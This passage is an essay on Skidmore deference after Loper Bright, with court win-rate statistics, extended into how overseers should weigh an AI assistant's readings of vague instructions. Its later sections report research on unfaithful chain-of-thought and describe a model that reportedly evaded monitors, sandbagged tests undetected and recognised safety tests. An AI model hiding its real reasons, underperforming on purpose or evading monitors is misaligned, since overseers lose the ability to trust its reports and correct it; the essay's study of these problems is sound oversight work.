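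McGinnis and Pillari answer that deference can also make the law less stable, because new administrations adopt new readings. They add that Congress could send more cases to a single appeals court, as it does with patents. The Supreme Court could also resolve more conflicts, since it now decides barely half as many cases as it did thirty or forty years ago.

Uniformity is a benefit, especially for people who must comply before any court has ruled. But it is an awkward reason to give weight under *Loper Bright*, because uniformity doesn't make a reading more likely to be correct. The sliding scale is also a rather poor way to get uniformity, since two courts can agree that the ferry guidance deserves weight and still disagree about whether that weight is enough to decide the case.

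### Whether true ties occur

Justice Scalia wrote that "in appellate opinions, there is no such thing as a tie", and he thought judges would almost never find the arguments on a statute exactly balanced. If he was right, the tiebreaker would have no effect, and Zaic's judge would decide every case just as a judge using independent judgment would.

Zaic concedes that ties are "exceptionally rare" and that appeals courts do not seem to have faced a case they considered close since *Loper Bright*. But he argues that ties are possible even if every statute has a single best meaning, because judges have limited time and information. He compares judges to baseball umpires, who cannot reliably tell whether the runner or the ball reached first base earlier if the two arrive within about 0.05 seconds of each other. One did arrive first, but the umpire has to make a call without knowing which.

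The comparison is helpful, though it makes ties look more common than Zaic allows. Judges do not measure their confidence in percentages, and few could distinguish 52 percent from 50. If a tie is any case in which a judge cannot tell which reading is better, ties may be fairly common. Published opinions are weak evidence that ties are rare, because a judge who has to justify a result has good reason to sound sure of it.

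A broader definition of a tie raises a problem like one Zaic criticizes in *Chevron*, where judges struggled to decide how unclear a statute had to be before they deferred. If a tie means roughly equal plausibility, judges will have to argue about what counts as roughly equal, and the tiebreaker will decide more of the cases that a sliding scale would. If it means exact equality, the tiebreaker will hardly ever apply. Zaic accepts this and defends the rule partly for the values it expresses.

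More than one tiebreaker would apply to some ties. If the ferry statute imposed a criminal penalty and the arguments were evenly balanced, lenity would favour the operator and Zaic's rule would favour the agency. Zaic considers lenity stronger because it has older roots and is connected with due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, so the operator should presumably win.

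### Differences in outcome and differences in wording

Much of the argument over whether to say "deference", "respect" or "weight" makes no difference to who wins a case. According to Zaic, at the Supreme Court argument in *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts remarked that people usually call *Skidmore* a deference doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh emphasised the power to persuade, and Justice Kagan said that *Skidmore* "has always meant nothing". Judge Nalbandian of the Sixth Circuit later listed half a dozen names for what an agency receives under *Skidmore* and concluded that it "comes down to persuasion, not control".

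If the evacuation study convinces a judge that Congress must have meant to protect everyone on board, the operator loses for the same reason whether she says she deferred to the agency or learned from it.

The choice of rule does matter if the judge finds the agency's stated arguments slightly weaker than the operator's but thinks the agency probably knows more than it has managed to explain. On a sliding scale, she can count that unstated knowledge and rule for the agency. Under a strict independent-judgment model or Zaic's tiebreaker, she must rule for the operator. Lawyers also disagree about whether she has to consider the agency's work at all. If she must, an appeals court can send her decision back for ignoring the guidance, even if she would reach the same result again.

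McGinnis and Pillari are less clear about how she should decide. Under educational Skidmore, they write, courts assess "reasoning, weight, and credibility independently". If credibility includes a record of careful work, their judge could still rule for the agency at 52 to 48, provided she would give the same credit to any other source with that record. But they also say that courts should not apply the Skidmore factors, and they describe thoroughness as a mere proxy for credibility. On that stricter view, she would rule for the operator.

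## What the case counts show

Hickman and Krueger named the two models of *Skidmore* review and checked which one judges followed by reading federal appeals court decisions that applied the standard from 2001 to 2005. The judges overwhelmingly used the sliding scale, and agencies won just over 60 percent of the time. From this, Hickman and Krueger concluded that *Skidmore* review was highly deferential, contrary to two smaller studies.

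An opinion that discusses an agency's thoroughness and consistency looks like an application of the sliding scale, even if the judge had already decided the case from the statute's text. A win rate of 60 percent shows deference only if agencies would have won less often without it. A court that gave agencies' interpretations no weight would still agree with them in many cases because they were right.

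### Appeals courts from 2003 to 2013

A larger study, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017), gives some idea of how often agencies win without deference. Barnett and Walker found 1,327 published appeals court opinions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron* and reviewed an agency's reading of a statute it administers. These opinions contained 1,558 readings. For each reading, the study recorded up to 37 facts, including the agency, the age of the reading, the standard the court applied and who won. Research assistants recorded the facts first, and Barnett or Walker then checked every decision.

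Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when courts applied *Chevron* deference, 56 percent when they applied *Skidmore* (168 interpretations) and 38.5 percent when they gave no deference (117 interpretations). Courts declined to choose a standard for another 107 interpretations, and agencies won about two-thirds of those.

The gap of 17.5 points between *Skidmore* and no deference is probably too large to be chance. But judges chose which standard to apply, so the gap may not measure the effect of *Skidmore* itself. Barnett and Walker accept that their data cannot show causation, but they doubt that judges picked the standard to suit their politics. Courts applied *Chevron* to 73.8 percent of conservative readings and 75.4 percent of liberal ones, which is fairly good evidence against political favouritism. Judges may still have withheld deference from readings they already thought were weak.

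The study also left out decisions that applied *Skidmore* without mentioning *Chevron*. Barnett and Walker coded 55 of these separately and found that agencies won 60 percent. Earlier studies of the appeals courts had put the figure at 55.1 percent for 1965, 60.6 percent for 1975 and 70.9 percent for 1984. Barnett and Walker treat the 1984 figure as an outlier. Agencies won more often in the Supreme Court. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer studied its decisions from 1984 to 2006 and found that agencies won 73.5 percent under *Skidmore*, 76.2 percent under *Chevron* and 66 percent with no deference.

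An average win rate is a rather poor test of *Skidmore* because the factors should help some readings and hurt others. If they helped and hurt equally often, the average would stay the same even if the factors had decided many cases. A better test is whether readings that do well on the factors win more often than readings that do badly. Barnett and Walker's figures allow a rough version of this test for one factor, consistency.

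| Age of the agency's reading | Agency wins under *Skidmore* | Agency wins under *Chevron* |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 67.6% of 71 | 87.6% of 410 |
| New, with no earlier reading | 46.2% of 26 | 74.7% of 194 |
| Replaced an earlier reading | 21.4% of 14 | 65.6% of 189 |
| Not clear from the opinion | 54.4% of 57 | 73.5% of 373 |

Under *Skidmore*, agencies' win rate was 46 percentage points higher for long-standing readings than for readings that replaced an earlier one. Some of this gap probably has nothing to do with the standard, because long-standing readings also did 22 points better under *Chevron*, where consistency was officially irrelevant. Barnett and Walker suggest that old readings may be better thought out and less aggressive. But the gap was about twice as wide under *Skidmore*, as one would expect if judges who applied it held a change of position against the agency.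 The main weakness of this evidence is that only 14 of the *Skidmore* readings had replaced an earlier one, and agencies won three of them.

The judges mentioned the consistency of the agency's reading in only 23.8 percent of the *Skidmore* decisions, and the agency's expertise in 42.9 percent. If consistency influenced them as much as the table suggests, they usually didn't say so in their opinions.

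### Counts since Loper Bright

The first count, a Bloomberg review described by the law firm Cooley (2024), covered 20 rulings from the four weeks after *Loper Bright*. Judges ruled against the agency in 13 of them, and only one ruling mentioned *Skidmore*.

Craig covered the first six months after *Loper Bright*, to 27 December 2024. She included all 111 appeals court decisions that cited the case and the 121 trial court decisions that the legal database Westlaw listed as discussing it in some depth. In 37 decisions on new agency rules, courts blocked, returned or struck down the rule in 31 (83.8 percent) and fully upheld it in only 6. But they upheld 54 of 76 agency orders (71 percent), such as permits and enforcement decisions. Excluding criminal and prisoner cases, the government won 62.8 percent of the time overall.

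The figure for new rules overstates the effect of *Loper Bright*. Sixteen of the 31 decisions only stopped a rule temporarily while the lawsuit continued. Several of the 31 concerned the same rule, in which the Department of Education extended a ban on sex discrimination in schools to gender identity. Craig also thinks courts would have rejected many of the rules even without *Loper Bright*. She suggests that rules fare worse than orders because they are more likely to interpret a statute in a new way.

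The Center for Progressive Reform published its count in June 2026. It examined 91 lower-court cases that dealt in substance with *Loper Bright* in the first fourteen months after the decision. It counted a case as an agency win if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court then struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57 percent. Craig counted what happened to the rule itself, which is partly why her figures for new rules look so much worse for agencies.

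| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed a precedent from the Chevron years | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| It found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| It found that Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| It chose the best reading and used *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| It chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
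| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(The Center prints 19 percent for the cases with an unambiguous statute, but 4 of 19 is 21 percent.)

Some decisions are hard to sort into categories like these. Craig describes a ruling in which a federal trial judge in Minnesota agreed with the Bureau of Prisons that a prisoner serving sentences for several crimes can't earn time credits if any of the crimes is ineligible for them. The judge noted that the criminal code elsewhere treats several sentences as a single term. He also relied on Congress's decision to let the Attorney General and the Bureau fill in details of the credit system, and he considered the Bureau's experience. Such a case could count as a grant of discretion, a use of the *Skidmore* factors, or both.

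Justice Department lawyers have done their own count. Lindsay Clayton, who works on tax cases for the department, said agencies were still winning about 60 percent of the time, according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. That is close to the Center's 57 percent, but the department says agencies won at a similar rate before *Loper Bright*, whereas the Center reports a significant drop from more than 70 percent. So whether *Loper Bright* seems to have changed much depends mostly on which earlier cases are compared with the new ones.

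The Center compares its own 57 percent, which covers cases of every kind, with Barnett and Walker's 77.4 percent, which covers only cases where the court had agreed to apply Chevron deference. A better comparison is Barnett and Walker's rate for all standards together, 71.4 percent, which makes the drop about 14 points instead of 20. The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but the older study covered only published appeals court decisions, and the kinds of cases may differ in other ways.

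### Fifteen cases with Skidmore factors

The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that considering the *Skidmore* factors does not appreciably change the outcome, because 53 and 56 percent are nearly equal. It advises agencies and advocates not to make *Skidmore* a major priority, but fifteen cases are far too few to support this advice.

Agencies won 8 of the 15 *Skidmore* cases. One more win would have raised their rate to 60 percent, above the 56 percent in the other group (19 of 34). The 95 percent confidence intervals, which give the range of underlying win rates that fit each result reasonably well, run from roughly 27 to 79 percent for the *Skidmore* cases and from roughly 38 to 73 percent for the others. The difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from about 33 points against the agencies to 28 points in their favour. The 17.5-point difference between *Skidmore*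 and no deference in Barnett and Walker's study is well inside that range.

Settling the matter would take a much larger study. If agencies won 55 percent of cases without the factors and 65 percent with them, a researcher would need about 375 cases of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Confidence intervals are useful here because the Center is advising people about future cases, so it matters how easily the result could have been different. They wouldn't be needed just to describe what happened in those fourteen months, because they are meant for samples and the Center was trying to count all the relevant cases. Barnett and Walker ran no significance tests on their own data for this reason.

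The comparison also leaves out the 19 cases in which the court found the statute unambiguous. The Center treats ambiguity as a preliminary question, as it was under *Chevron*. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that defends *Loper Bright*, points out that nothing in the decision requires this. If those 19 cases also count as decisions on the best reading, and if none of them used the factors, agencies won 8 of 15 cases with the factors (53 percent) and 23 of 53 without them (43 percent). The factors now appear to help. This difference could easily be chance too, but the result depends heavily on how the cases are categorized.

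The Center counted a case as using the factors if the court gave weight to something like a long and consistent practice, even if it never cited *Skidmore*. It admits that some of these courts may not have had the standard in mind. This was probably better than searching for the name alone, but a case would still be counted among the other 34 if the judge was impressed by an agency's consistency and didn't mention it.

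Most courts that discussed the factors used them to support the agency's reading, but a handful used them against it, for example because the agency had departed from past practice. The Center does not say how many of the seven losses were of this kind. If most were, the factors may have mattered a good deal, helping some agencies win and others lose. Those effects could cancel out, leaving the average at 53 percent, the same as if the factors had made no difference.

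### How two advocacy groups read the numbers

The Center for Progressive Reform supports regulation and presented its results accordingly. Its companion post, *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, says the lower win rate suggests a significant increase in "judicial second-guessing of agencies". Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, replied in July 2026 that *Loper Bright* should produce such a drop. In his view, *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers, and judges are now correcting them.

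Agencies will lose more often if judges start rejecting unlawful readings they used to accept, but also if they start rejecting good ones. Telling which has happened requires an independent view of which readings were right, which a win rate doesn't provide.

Mulvey also says that by the Center's estimate agencies now win about as often as they did before *Chevron*. But the Center compared its estimate of 57 percent with win rates under *Skidmore* from a study of 2003 to 2013, when *Chevron* was still in force. Agencies may have done better before *Chevron*, at least in the Supreme Court. Thomas Merrill, whose figures Barnett and Walker report, found that the Court agreed with agencies 75 percent of the time in the three years before the decision and 70 percent from 1984 to 1990.

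The two groups largely agree that *Skidmore* now makes little difference. The Foundation thinks this reflects the Supreme Court's method, which treats an agency's reading only as evidence of what the statute's words meant to the public when Congress passed it. Early and consistent readings can be such evidence, but expertise usually can't. This may explain why courts used the *Skidmore* factors in only 15 of 49 cases. But if the Foundation is right, an agency with an early and consistent reading should still have an advantage. The Center's count would be more useful if it separated those readings from ones that rely on expertise.

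### What a win rate leaves out

People decide whether to sue partly on their chances of winning, so a change in the standard also changes which cases reach a court. Suppose courts would uphold 90 of an agency's 100 readings under a lenient standard and 60 under a strict one. If the parties settle or drop every clear case and litigate only the 20 closest, the agency will win about half of its cases under either standard, even though 30 more readings would fail under the strict one.

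Real parties are less selective than this. Someone facing deportation may appeal despite poor odds because the alternative is worse, and immigration accounted for 30.6 percent of the readings in Barnett and Walker's study. But Barnett and Walker report from their experience as litigators that companies and individuals often didn't bother to challenge a reading that was likely to receive deference. Those unchallenged readings do not appear in any of these counts.

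The overall win rate also depends on which agencies are in court. In the same study, the EEOC, whose pregnancy guideline failed in *Gilbert*, won 42.9 percent of its cases across all standards, and the Federal Communications Commission won 82.5 percent. A year with more employment discrimination cases and fewer telecommunications cases would therefore have a lower win rate, even if no judge had changed approach.

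Agencies also adapt to the standard they expect. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of officials who draft agency rules agreed, at least somewhat, that *Chevron* made them more willing to read their powers aggressively. If agencies take more risks when courts are lenient, leniency will raise their win rate less than one would expect. Many of the rules that courts reviewed in late 2024 dated from a time when agencies could still hope for *Chevron* deference. Agencies may now be reading their powers more cautiously, and as courts review the newer rules, the win rate may rise again without judges becoming any more generous.

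Judges may cite an agency's long experience to support a decision they would have reached anyway. Case counts include these decisions as uses of *Skidmore*, along with those in which the factors changed the result.

The same difficulty affects the more striking figures. Under *Chevron*, agencies won 93.8 percent of the readings that reached the second step and 39 percent of those that courts resolved at the first step. In the Center's count, they won 89 percent of the cases in which the court found a grant of discretion. A judge who finds that Congress left a question to the agency has nearly decided the case, so these rates are weak evidence of how an agency would do if it argued harder for discretion.

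Stiglitz tried to allow for several of these problems. He used language models, trained on months of coding by legal experts, to screen about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. He compared how agencies fared in three periods: up to about 1937, from then until *Chevron* in 1984, and from *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*. Because the judges also changed between periods, he repeated the comparison, adjusting for who was on the bench. For changes he could not observe, such as bolder readings by agencies, he worked out best and worst cases, and the true effect almost certainly lies between them.

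He found no consistent link between a period's deference rules and how often agencies won, in either the Supreme Court or the appeals courts. The evidence was especially clear for the change to *Chevron*. A narrower study, *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron* (Orr, Trinh and Yin, 2026), supports him. It found that the Food and Drug Administration won about as often before *Chevron* as after it, although courts came to rely heavily on the decision in their opinions.

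These results are compatible with the large gaps that Barnett and Walker found between standards. If judges gave Chevron deference mostly to readings they would have accepted anyway, agencies would win far more often in those cases than in others, but their overall win rate would not rise when the Supreme Court introduced the rule. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Court's decisions on which documents qualified for Chevron deference limited the judges' choice. Stiglitz's comparison also doesn't isolate *Skidmore*, because courts could apply it in both the second and the third period. The comparison is better evidence about what happens when the Supreme Court changes the general rule than about whether a careful bulletin does better than a careless letter.

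Stiglitz suggests that judges' workload may matter more than the deference standard. Courts don't have time to examine most agency readings from scratch, so they have a reason to accept those readings under any standard. In the few cases judges care strongly about, every standard is flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. He therefore proposes studying times when courts gained capacity, such as the expansion of law clerks in 1930 and of judgeships in 1978, to see whether judges with more help defer less.

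## Whether an AI's reading of instructions should count only for its stated reasons

People who oversee AI systems are short of time, like Stiglitz's busy judges, but on a larger scale. An assistant that manages a company's files may have to interpret dozens of vague instructions a day, and nobody can give each one the attention that the Ninth Circuit gave to four petty thefts.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, look to law for ways to supervise AI systems. They note that in American administrative law, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons given for it. In their view, the duty to give reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials as they decide. They suggest that AI systems should also have to justify their decisions, which might help even where people can no longer supervise them directly. Their proposal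 is closer to *Chenery* than to *Skidmore*. The comparison with *Skidmore* that follows goes beyond their argument and is not theirs.

### An assistant in the place of an agency

In this comparison, the person who gives an instruction stands for Congress, the AI system for the agency, and the overseer (the person or process that checks the system's reading) for the court. The parallel holds fairly well at the start, because an assistant, like the Administrator in *Skidmore*, often has facts that the reviewer lacks. An assistant that has opened every file in a folder knows more about its contents than a manager who glances at the list.

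Timing is one place where the parallel fails. People affected by a new regulation can often ask a court to block it before it does much harm. But an assistant may delete a file before anyone realises the instruction was unclear, and a later finding that it misread the instruction won't restore the file.

The overseer also usually hears from only one side. In *Skidmore*, Swift's lawyers and the employees' lawyers each had a reason to look for faults in the Administrator's position. When an assistant explains why it moved some files, there is no opposing party to look for faults in its explanation. An overseer could ask another AI system to argue the opposite case, but if the two systems had similar training, they might well miss the same things.

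An assistant also has an advantage over an agency, because it can ask its user what she meant by "old", while no official can ask the Congress of 1938 what it meant by working time. Kolt and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires agents who act for someone else, such as employees, to seek clarification. The user may also be the overseer, as if Congress itself reviewed the agency's work. She then has little need to interpret her own words, because she knows what she wanted. A judge looks for the best meaning of an enacted text, whereas an assistant is mostly trying to find out what one person wants.

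### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says a model should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. When it can take actions in the world, it should be more cautious and try to minimise irreversible harm. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files on it.

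According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added its principles on limited autonomy and side effects in September 2025. The notes on later revisions, the latest from August 2026, list no change to these principles.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, relies more on judgment. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation and ask about genuine ambiguity, but Anthropic also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

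Both companies thus want their models to ask sometimes but not constantly. OpenAI gives a good reason for the limit: users who must confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. These rules concern how a model should arrive at a reading, but an overseer still has to decide how far to trust that reading.

### Three policies for an overseer

An overseer could accept any reasonable reading, as courts did under *Chevron*. This takes little effort and is sensible when mistakes are easy to correct. If a user asks for "a word that means happy" and gets one word when she wanted several, she can ask again.

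The main justification for *Chevron*, the presumption that Congress had left the agency a choice of policy, does not apply to AI models. OpenAI does not want its models to have policies of their own and allows them to pursue only goals that their instructions entail. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that even benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. An assistant that chooses a reasonable but inferior reading has therefore made a mistake, though perhaps one small enough to tolerate, unless the user gave it discretion by saying something like "sort these however you like".

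The overseer could instead accept a reading only as far as its stated reasons convince her. This protects best against a serious error, because she can find a faulty step before it does harm. It also works when the assistant is new or the situation is unlike any it has handled before. But checking the reasons takes time, and she may find a wrong argument persuasive.

An overseer could instead ignore the AI's stated reasons and rely on its measured record of success. Raz's argument for following whoever makes fewer mistakes supports this approach, and so does the large number of readings. A record is most useful for routine tasks where errors are found quickly, and much less useful for rare disasters. If an overseer checks 300 readings and finds no mistake, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. She would need about 30,000 checks without a mistake to be equally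 sure that the rate is below one in 10,000. Some errors also stay hidden for years. For example, a company may not notice that a contract is missing until it needs it in a lawsuit.

Whether a person should review an assistant's reading of an instruction depends on the costs of a mistake and of a review. Suppose the assistant misreads 2 percent of one type of instruction, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the misreadings at a cost of $2 per review. On average, a review prevents 1.6 percent of the cost of a misreading, so it pays for itself only if a misreading costs more than $125. Misfiling a memo costs less than that, but losing a signed contract could cost far more. If the assistant improves to one misreading in a thousand, the threshold rises to $2,500. If the misreading rate stays at 2 percent but constant requests for approval wear the reviewer down until she catches only 20 percent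 of misreadings, the threshold is $500.

The policies therefore work better together than separately. A reviewer can use the assistant's record and the stakes to choose which readings to examine, and the stated reasons to decide what happens to those readings. For the most serious errors, a fixed rule, such as never permanently deleting a signed document without asking, may be better than any of the three. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but accepts that rules make most sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical.

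### Deleting the old drafts

Suppose an office manager tells an assistant to "delete the old drafts" in a folder of supplier contracts. The folder contains eleven unsigned versions of various agreements and one signed agreement from 2022, which a new agreement replaced in 2025. The manager might loosely call everything before the current contract a draft. Before acting, the assistant writes a note:

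> "Drafts" here means unsigned versions. The 2022 agreement is signed, so it is not a draft, although the 2025 agreement has replaced it. It may still matter in a dispute over goods delivered before 2025. The manager kept signed contracts in two earlier clean-ups. I plan to move the eleven unsigned versions to the recycle bin and leave the 2022 agreement in place until the manager confirms.

An overseer could score the note on Justice Jackson's factors like this:

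| Factor | Assessment of the note | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | The assistant found the signature and the replacement agreement. It did not check whether the company has to keep old contracts for a fixed period. | Fair |
| Validity of reasoning | People rarely call a signed contract a draft. The point about past deliveries is plausible, but it depends on the wording of both agreements, which the note does not discuss. | Good |
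| Consistency | The reading matches two earlier clean-ups, if the activity log confirms them. | Fair |
| Anything else that persuades | The assistant has examined every file, and the manager can undo the plan. But the assistant has no information about why she wants the drafts gone. | Fair |

The overseer should accept this reading. Most of its weight comes from the signature, which she can check in a minute. A note arguing that the agreement is an old draft because it is obsolete would carry little weight, since being obsolete only makes a document old.

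The agreement is less safe under the other two policies. An overseer who accepts any reasonable reading might let the assistant delete it, since some people use "draft" that loosely. An overseer who relies on a record of 99 percent success would accept whichever reading the assistant chose.

A court usually has to pick one meaning, but the assistant can avoid part of the problem by deleting the files that are drafts on either reading and asking about the remaining one. OpenAI recommends more caution in a similar example, where a user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In OpenAI's preferred response, the model offers to show a list first and to archive the emails instead. That may be too cautious, since the user asked for deletion. Moving the files to the recycle bin gives much the same protection and still does what the manager asked.

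Suppose, though, that the assistant actually kept the 2022 agreement because it was a PDF and training had made the assistant unlikely to delete PDFs. The note would be just as convincing and the contract just as safe. But the next signed contract might be a Word file, and the assistant might delete it. A false explanation can mislead an overseer about what the assistant will do next, even if it does no harm in the current case.

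### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's stated reasons faithful to the extent that those reasons produced its answer. Most experiments on faithfulness examine the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes reasoning as post hoc if its steps serve to justify a predetermined answer, which is close to what courts mean by a post hoc rationalization.

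One way to detect this is to introduce something that could influence the model's answer and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biases to prompts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a simple version of the test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is one of the other options. If the model switches to the professor's option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

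In tests with planted biases, such as hints toward a particular answer, models often leave the bias out of their reasoning, according to Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues, as its subtitle indicates, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point when the hint leads the model to a real argument, since a judge who learns an argument from a brief can honestly give it without naming the brief. The point is weaker when the hint contains no argument. If the model changed its answer only because the prompt said a professor preferred another one, reasoning that doesn't mention the professor omits what an overseer most needs to know.

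Planted hints are also artificial, and studies of unfaithfulness usually need careful set-ups like these. Arcuschin and colleagues, who cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) as an example, tested whether ordinary questions produce the same problem. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the things compared, such as whether one river is longer than another and the reverse, so that the correct answer was yes to one and no to the other. They asked 15 models from six developers each question ten times.

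They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions, which random errors would rarely meet together. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

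| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. In other cases, a model gave the same film different release dates, depending on which date supported its answer.

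These results look like rationalization, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that rewording a question might make a model recall different facts and reach a different answer because of them. However, they also found that a model's internal activity partly encodes the lean towards yes or no before it writes any reasoning. This is good evidence that something other than the written argument influences the answer, though they call their findings preliminary.

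The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions between answers to paired questions, so a model with consistent but false explanations would pass. All the models tested are also now well behind the best available. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a good result on questions about rivers is weak evidence of faithfulness on contracts.

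An AI's stated reasons for its reading may be especially unreliable when instructions are unclear. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model leaned only weakly towards an answer. When it leaned strongly, it mostly gave the same answer with or without written reasoning. If this result holds for instructions, the AI's explanation is least reliable when the right reading is uncertain, which is also when an overseer is most likely to want one.

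### GPT-6 Astra and harder-to-read reasoning

An overseer also needs the reasoning to reveal what the model is doing, which researchers call monitorability. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors from its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document that calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.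 OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

These findings make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of an innocent process, because a model may be able to produce it whether or not the process is innocent. But they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra misstates its reasons when somebody asks it to tidy a folder.

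Astra's measured record also improved, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An overseer who relies on records should therefore trust Astra more than Sol, while one who relies on written reasoning has grounds to trust it less. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

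A model's reasoning may become even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same parts of the network repeatedly. This lets a model do more work without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

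### Recording reasons before acting

Even so, an assistant should write its note before it deletes anything. If it explains itself only after the manager complains, its explanation will deserve as much suspicion as the affidavits in *Overton Park*. The note gives the overseer a chance to stop the deletion. She can also compare it with the activity log afterwards to see whether the assistant deleted eleven files or twelve.

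A note written before the deletion, as *Chenery* would require, can still be a rationalization. The Arcuschin experiments suggest that a model may have largely settled on an answer before it writes anything. The note may also differ from the reasoning the model wrote while working. OpenAI hides some models' chains of thought from users and developers, except possibly in summary, partly because they may contain material that breaks its rules.

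A better check is to change a fact the note relies on. The overseer could give the assistant a copy of the folder in which the 2022 agreement has no signature. If the signature was the real reason for keeping the agreement, the assistant should treat it as a draft. If the assistant still keeps it, the note left something out. Researchers do something similar when they cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it to see whether the answer changes.

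An overseer can rerun an AI's decision without the stated reason to see whether the result changes, whereas no judge could rerun Wilbur Ross's census decision without the Voting Rights Act to see whether he would still have wanted the question. Cost limits this advantage, and so does the ability of some AI systems to recognise safety tests, which Kolt and colleagues note. Such systems may behave differently when tested.

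An assistant that has not passed such checks has not earned the extra weight that Jackson gave the Administrator's views because of his experience. The overseer can still accept the assistant's argument that a signed contract is not a draft, because she can assess that argument herself. But if the assistant reports only that its experience with many such folders favours keeping the agreement, she should give that report as much weight as the assistant's measured record on similar folders supports.

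## When an AI argues better than the person who checks it

An overseer who accepts an assistant's argument on its merits relies on her own ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Judges do the same under *Skidmore*, which ties the weight of an agency's reading to its "power to persuade". But persuasiveness is evidence that a reading is right only if wrong readings persuade less often than right ones. An AI system might be much better at arguing than the office manager who reads its note, whereas agency lawyers are rarely much better at it than the judge who reads their brief.

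Suppose that 80 percent of an assistant's readings are right and that the right ones persuade the overseer 95 percent of the time. The table shows what happens to every 100 readings, depending on how often the wrong ones also persuade her.

| How often wrong readings persuade her | Right readings she accepts | Wrong readings she accepts | Chance that an accepted reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
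| 30% | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| 60% | 76 | 12 | 86% |
| 90% | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| 95% | 76 | 19 | 80% |

If she accepts 30 percent of the mistaken readings, she stops 14 of the 20. At 90 percent she stops two, and her approval raises the chance that a reading is right by only one point. At 95 percent she might as well accept everything unread. She can't tell from the notes which row applies to her, because she finds every reading she accepts convincing. An argument's source stops mattering once a reader has fully assessed the argument, but she may be wrong to think she has.

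### True and false answers in conversation

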